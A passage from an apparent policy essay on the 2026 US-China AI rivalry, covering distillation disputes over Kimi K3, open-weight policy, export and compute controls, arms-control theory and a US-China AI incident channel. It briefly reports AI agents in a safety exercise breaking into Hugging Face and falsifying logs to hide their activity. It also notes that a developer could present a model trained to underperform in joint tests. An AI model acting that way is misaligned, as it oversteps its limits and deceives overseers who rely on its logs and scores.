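Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, and he called the theft of American technology "unacceptable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most powerful. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House account.

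Moonshot denied the distillation charge. It told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's gains came from original architectural changes, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Once the weights were published on 27 July, anyone could inspect the model's architecture, but the weights don't show where the training data came from or how much of the improvement came from the new design.

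In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation and attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That is a lot of data for the last stage of training but little for the first. DeepSeek taught its R1 model to reason with about 800,000 selected examples, so 200 million exchanges would be 250 times as many. But it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Even at a generous 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 400 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of that amount, and several companies would have shared them. Copying on this scale could sharpen a model's skills, but it could not have built Kimi K3's general ability. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, similarly says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation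 matters for the last stage of training, while the first and largest stage needs computing power.

Better evidence that distillation had helped the Chinese companies came in November, after the American companies had tightened their defences. Anthropic says its countermeasures cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. People familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed both, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One said that Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts are anonymous and do not show how much Kimi K3 owed to Claude. But if blocking distillation did slow the companies, it had probably been helping them.

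The quarrel mattered because officials drew different conclusions about China from the same test scores. An official who thought Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by copying could still believe that Chinese engineers were well behind, and would expect better account security to restore the American lead. One who believed Moonshot's explanation had to accept that the company could nearly match American laboratories with far less money. After the release, officials could hardly deny that Kimi K3 was good, but they could keep their earlier opinion of its developers.

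### Blacklist, letter and retreat

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that by 20 July officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, such as procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating harsher options, including sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those firms.

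It was never clear how adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have stopped anyone from using Kimi K3. The list mainly controls what Americans sell to a company, and copies of the weights were already on American computers by the end of July, so a listing would have affected Moonshot's purchases more than Kimi K3's users. GZERO Media, however, describes a listing as cutting off American access without a licence.

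The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About two dozen companies signed at first, including Nvidia, and the list later grew to more than 200 names, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that declined. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably strong models. They call distillation a widely used technique and want targeted legal measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The letter does not mention China, although a proposal to ban Chinese models prompted it, and does not suggest that open models might ease relations between governments.

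Nearly 200 start-ups sent a letter of their own, arguing that they could not afford the best closed models. "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die," Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle said, as quoted by CEPA. Dario Amodei made the opposing case on the day Moonshot published the weights, writing that a developer that has released a model can no longer withdraw access to it, update its safeguards or prevent misuse. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the risk is that outsiders "can possess" the model, rather than only see it. Much of the American dispute was thus about criminals and hackers anywhere obtaining the technology, and had little to do with what Beijing and Washington believed about each other.

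The companies involved also had money at stake. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" about market power with security added on. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while Nvidia and Microsoft earn more when customers run open models. OpenAI was on both sides, since it also signed the letter and told the Times that both open and closed models have a role.

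The administration retreated on 4 August, when officials told the leading American laboratories that its new safety testing programme would exempt open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Under the voluntary programme, laboratories let the government examine their closed models 30 days before release. The exemption was a setback for Amodei, who wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. The government could still test open-weight models, because CAISI needs no permission to test a model it can download.

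*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the situation in mid-October, and the table combines that account with the earlier reports.

| Measure against Chinese open models | Position in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List, over distillation | No listing |
| Sanctions or a ban on cloud companies serving the developers | Dropped for the time being |
| Government testing before release | Closed models only, and voluntary |
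| Ban on use by federal agencies | House bill, introduced 1 October |
| Ban on use by the Defense Department | Clause in the Senate's draft defence bill |

The last two measures would reach beyond the Chinese models themselves. The House bill would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, and the Senate clause covers models that others derive from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation. An American supplier that wants government contracts would have a reason to avoid Kimi K3 altogether. The administration turned to making American models more competitive. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released an open-weight coding model in early October.

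### Beijing's reasons for open models

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the first time he had attended since it began in 2018. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the speed of AI's advance. The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts describe WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

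Xi emphasized fairness, warning of "new historical injustices" if poorer countries lacked access to AI and promising AI as an "international public good". The day before his speech, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV was blunter, describing "another order" in which all countries would build an open-source AI ecosystem together. Chinese state media have also portrayed American technology controls as an "AI Iron Curtain". These messages were meant to assure third countries that China will share AI, but they give officials in Washington no reason to feel safer.

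Outside observers give more practical motives. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips, and outside developers who download a model help to improve it and make it run on cheaper hardware. Sharma told GZERO Media that this free help is especially useful to a company trying to catch up with a leader. Another motive is influence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that open models travel abroad without an export licence and give China leverage over the countries that rely on them. People who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, found that it was built on DeepSeek's V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The article adds that an institution that can spread a resource "can also meter it", which gives rivals a reason to worry about Chinese openness even when they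 know exactly how good the models are.

Of these Chinese statements, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's remark in October about a proposal to restrict exports comes closest to reassurance. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the spokesperson as saying that China wanted AI to promote "shared prosperity and common security" and would support open-source development. By security, the spokesperson meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals. None of the Chinese statements described here includes the argument that Americans who can inspect Chinese models will fear China less. That argument may exist elsewhere, in specialist journals or private talks, but Beijing did not make it publicly when it had the most obvious occasion.

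### Limits on open releases

Before Kimi K3 was released, some researchers expected China to limit open models. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in early July that open models were approaching the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. He said China might then "make the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release. China's planning ministry had already tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body had started drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

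Mythos was a closed model, and Chinese analysts could examine it only through American reports. If it helped persuade Beijing to keep future models closed, as Witzke's reasoning suggests, evidence of an American capability made the Chinese side less open without any transfer of technology.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. The draft would require a licence to export the weights and private technical core of any model that passes one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

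- *Computing power.* The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model comes near this, since the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many.
- *Size.* The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- *Rank.* The model is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

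The ministry did not say which rankings count, and rankings rarely agree, so officials would have wide discretion. The size test is easier to apply but easier to avoid, because a developer can stay under the threshold by designing a model of 1.9 trillion parameters. The test will cover more models as developers build larger ones. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

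The draft may change open releases less than the headlines suggested. It exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 stays available, and it provides automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could also keep selling access to their strongest models through websites and apps. Public comment ran until 15 November. Meanwhile, the ministry required companies to register such exports in advance, and its form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The exemption for public models gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

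If officials did use the licences to stop open releases, foreigners would lose access to the technology but keep most of the evidence about what Chinese models can do. CAISI could still test a Chinese model through its online service, but the evidence would be weaker because the developer could watch the tests or change the model partway through. Chinese policy would then fit Bostrom's distinction between openness about capability and openness about technology fairly well.

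### Slower releases in the autumn

Washington's strongest measure came on 19 November, in a Commerce Department rule that now requires licences for overseas data centres renting Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. DeepSeek used only 512 chips for the main reinforcement learning behind R1, so a project of that size could continue without a licence. But DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 750 chips instead of two, and Kimi K3 is much larger than V3. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek used a reduced version of the H100.

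The department did use the Entity List four days later, but against suppliers of computing power. It added Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, several affiliates of the cloud company Megaspeed, and Megaspeed itself, which was under investigation over chips that may have reached China. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing "erroneous" and promised to fight it, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

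Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets its 750 billion parameters match models three or four times the size. Reports of the release include no independent test of that claim. A source told Reuters that GLM-5.5 might not appear until early 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations estimated that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027.

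Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He also thinks the pressure to use domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to outside restrictions. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

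These delays will also make silence from Chinese laboratories harder to interpret. In the invented example of a regular publisher that goes quiet, six silent months raised the estimated chance of a hidden model from 10 to 25 per cent. If a shortage of chips makes silence just as likely at a laboratory with nothing to hide as at one with a hidden model, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Washington has probably slowed its rivals, but it has also made one of its own warning signs less reliable. If Moonshot publishes nothing by the summer of 2027, analysts won't be able to tell whether it lacks chips, lacks a licence from Beijing or is withholding a model.

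### A steadier or a sharper rivalry?

The case that the rivalry has become steadier rests on Washington's restraint. A committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, and there were public calls for sanctions after Kimi K3, but officials acted on neither. Trump and Xi went ahead with their September summit and agreed to continue talks about AI. Sacks suggested in the autumn that technical defences at companies such as Anthropic could make government intervention in open models less urgent. Ryan Etzcorn, of Ankura China Advisors, placed even Beijing's export proposal in the context of "steadier relations with the West", though he added that China would not stand still. On this view, each government now limits specific dangers and leaves most of the trade in models alone.

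Others see the contest intensifying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the US government and American laboratories as jointly clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, said in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that Washington keeps "patching" its controls as China's AI capabilities advance. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lim and Wen call the dispute over open-weight models a new geopolitical fault line. On this view, the summer's restraint was a pause before a summit, followed by the November rule.

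The dates fit the second view a little better, but they don't show that the open releases caused the tightening. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and a scandal over Megaspeed's links to Huang dominated the weeks around the November rule. The United States would have targeted chip sales through South-East Asia even if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed.

The restraint is more clearly connected to openness. In August, officials gave way to companies that sell chips and cloud services and to hundreds of start-ups that had built their products on downloaded Chinese models. Those firms would have had less to defend if Moonshot had sold Kimi K3 only as a service. Information about the model's abilities played little part, and accounts of the decision don't suggest that officials relaxed because tests had shown Kimi K3 to be behind.

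## 2021 to 2026: informing a rival without releasing weights

An open release gives a rival both evidence about a model and the model itself. Researchers have proposed ways to provide only the evidence, including published test results, joint tests and outside evaluators inside laboratories. Most of these transfer little technology, but a rival can hardly check the simplest ones, and the more revealing ones expose other secrets. In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on more modest measures, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

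### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps that make rivals less likely to fight by accident or through a misunderstanding, usually without limiting their weapons. Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and advance notice of military exercises. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. They worried that the limits of machine learning could start an unwanted conflict, and singled out nuclear operations as an area of risk. Their suggestions include more openness about how armed forces test AI systems, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, like the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea.

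Knowing how a rival tests its systems shows how careful the rival is, rather than how good the systems are. Judging by the volunteers in the 2026 race experiment, the rival's caution may matter more than its lead.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a workshop about general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The participants proposed six measures:

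- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- sharing of data sets and evaluations

None of the six measures requires a developer to publish weights. They come close to what Bostrom wanted in 2017, which was openness about capabilities without releasing code. But none of the ten institutions behind the proceedings, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, is Chinese.

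### Why inspections are hard to accept

A system card is easy to publish because the developer decides what goes into it, but it is harder to disclose information that a suspicious rival would believe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to stop an arms race, even though both would save money, because neither will admit inspectors who could see where it is weak as well as whether it is cheating. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

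Their model has a builder, who could arm in secret, and a watcher, who wants to be sure he doesn't. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race, and the watcher can share the saving with the builder as long as he complies. Suppose the saving is worth 10 in total. A secret weapon would leave the builder 40 better off than he would be with no deal, each attempt to build one costs him 2, and one in four succeeds. An attempt is then worth 0.25 × 40 − 2 = 8 to him.

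By cheating he risks losing his reward, which can be worth up to 10. He loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then learns of the weapon. He also loses it if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it. If she detects a share τ of failed attempts, she can keep him honest when

(0.25 + 0.75τ) × 10 ≥ 8.

She must therefore detect at least 73 per cent of them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, an attempt would be worth 2, and detecting 11 per cent would be enough.

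If the watcher's spies and satellites cannot do that well, the builder has to let inspectors in. What they see may help her win an arms race or a war, so she may be tempted to break the deal herself. The saving of 10 must cover both her temptation and the builder's temptation to expel the inspectors and arm. The builder's temptation is worth 8, so the deal survives only if the inspections are worth no more than 2 to her, a limit called the security requirement. When only one attempt in ten succeeds, the inspections could be worth up to 8. These numbers are invented and leave out the article's small discount on future gains. A capability that a state can build quickly is therefore doubly hard to control, because the watcher needs to see more and the builder can safely show her less.

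In the 1920s, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. Shipyards took years to build the ships, in full view, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civil to military production and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would show how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

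A rival can misread a refusal to be inspected, as the United States did with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared for his life, because the inspectors wanted to search his palaces and the office in charge of his personal security while the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes were still running. An AI laboratory may also turn away foreign testers for other reasons, such as protecting its training methods, and its rivals may wrongly conclude that it is hiding a dangerous model.

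Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first asked for inspections of any site at any time, then realised it could not accept them at home. The resulting treaty used a sensor at one factory to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing anything about the other missiles made there.

AI fits the theory imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a builder reveals a new weapon at once to gain bargaining power, but a laboratory can secretly use an unreleased model for its own research. They also assume that arming uses up resources without benefiting civilians, whereas AI has civilian uses. They acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out deals such as a ban on all mechanised vehicles between the wars, which would have been easy to check but would have badly damaged the civilian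 economy.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the prospects for controlling a technology with both civilian and military uses depend on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. AI looks hard to control on both counts, since the same model can write office software and browser exploits, and both companies and armies use it.

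### Weights, system cards and joint tests

Coe and Vaynman wrote about agreements that limit arms, but the same trade-off applies to a developer who wants to reassure a rival without limiting anything. The rival still needs evidence it can trust, and the developer still has secrets to protect.

A developer who publishes weights for a rival to inspect gives away the secret itself, and the rival still learns only the minimum of what the developer can do. A developer who is ahead therefore gives up a lot by using published weights to reassure anyone.

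A system card gives away almost nothing, but the reader has to trust the company that wrote it. Outsiders can check some of the figures if the model is on sale. They cannot check the ones that matter most to a security service, such as scores for writing exploits, because the version on sale refuses many dangerous requests. Fearon's objection to boasts applies here too, because a company gains customers by exaggerating a model's general ability and may avoid regulation by playing down its dangers. But a system card can describe an unreleased model, which outside tests of products on sale can't cover.

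In a joint test, evaluators from both sides could agree on the tasks, run them on the developer's computers and publish only the scores. This would work rather like the missile sensor, since the rival would see real results without getting the weights. The test would also be too small to be much use for distillation. Even at a thousand exchanges per attempt, the 350 attempts in the British institute's short cyber test would come to less than 0.2 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic linked to suspected distillation.

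Other secrets are harder to protect. A test of hacking or biological skills is a list of dangerous tasks, and the other side can learn from the evaluators' prompts and tools how to get more out of its own models. A developer who has seen the tasks can also train on them, after which the scores mean little. Because the developer chooses which model to present, it could offer an older one or one trained to do badly, so a joint test, like released weights, shows only the minimum the developer can do.

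### Evaluators inside laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can ask about models the company has never released. On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies let evaluators from outside organisations work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. He presented this as the first of three steps, followed by coordination among companies on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

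With enough access, embedded evaluators could estimate a company's maximum capability, which no test of a released model can do. They could see which training runs had finished, which models employees were using and how those models scored without safeguards. They would also see the training methods, the data and the plans for the next model. These secrets are in the same place as the evidence, so the security cost, in the arms-control theory's terms, is high if the evaluators pass them on.

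Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a third-party monitor that sees everything but reports only whether the state is keeping its promise. This works only if both sides trust the monitor, and the American record in Iraq is discouraging because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams. The same doubt would apply to AI. An American evaluator at Anthropic might convince American officials, but Chinese officials would have to take the evaluator's word, much as they have to trust CAISI's figures for Mythos Preview. Beijing would find a Chinese evaluator more convincing, but Washington would be very unlikely to allow one in. The two pledges also cover only two companies, so even perfect reports from their evaluators would not show the limit of American capabilities.

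The table compares these instruments with published weights and with a channel for reporting incidents.

| Instrument | Can the rival verify it? | Does it show the maximum? | Technology transferred | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes, by running them | No, only a minimum | The whole model | No |
| System card | Partly, if the model is on sale | Only if the company includes unreleased models | Almost none | Past cards stay public, but the company can stop |
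| Joint test | Yes, for the model presented | No, only a minimum | Little, mostly test methods | Yes, though the rival keeps the scores |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if it trusts them | Possibly, for one company | Little, or a great deal if they leak | Yes, but outsiders would notice |
| Incident channel | Only if the incident affects its own systems | No | Almost none | Yes |

An arrangement that a company can end has the advantage that ending it can serve as a warning. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a builder who expels the inspectors alerts the watcher at once, whereas one who secretly cheats while they remain may go undetected for a while. If Anthropic or OpenAI removed its evaluators, other governments would have reason to ask what had changed.

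### The incident channel and the dialogue

Washington and Beijing held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 and met again in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation in Switzerland treated the American fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

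The Trump administration showed little interest until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The announcement thus helped to restart talks between the two governments without any transfer of technology.

The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met Xi in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Beijing was more reserved. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep talking through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" but wanted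 the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face and tried to hide their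 activity by falsifying logs.

Such a channel could correct a misperception of intentions. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a call could explain that it was an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would make the same call. To be believed, the caller would have to hand over evidence such as the agents' logs, which would show what the model can do and how. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

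The military hotline between the two countries shows that a channel between rivals may not last. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials began work on better crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 but announced no specific agreement.

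On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he wanted the dialogue at the next meeting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange came closer to the researchers' proposals than anything else the governments discussed that autumn, although it concerns testing methods and not results.

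Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes well beyond the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, since an officer who approves every machine recommendation looks much the same from outside as one who thinks about each. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump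 a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The leaders therefore did discuss AI before the end of November, as planned. VOA's report on the outcome does not mention the incident channel, so it is unclear whether the channel has started operating.

Neither side treated the talks as a reason to slow down. The Commerce Department's limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad came in the same week as the summit. Afterwards Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump repeated that whoever wins at AI wins. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations allowed. He said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates cooperation, but that the dialogue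 could still serve as a confidence-building measure.

The understandings reached in Shenzhen also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. A 2026 book on arms control by Vaynman finds that rivals tend to replace informal understandings with lightly monitored agreements when domestic politics becomes uncertain. Trump and Xi have promised an action plan for "strategic stability", which could put the rule on human control in writing.
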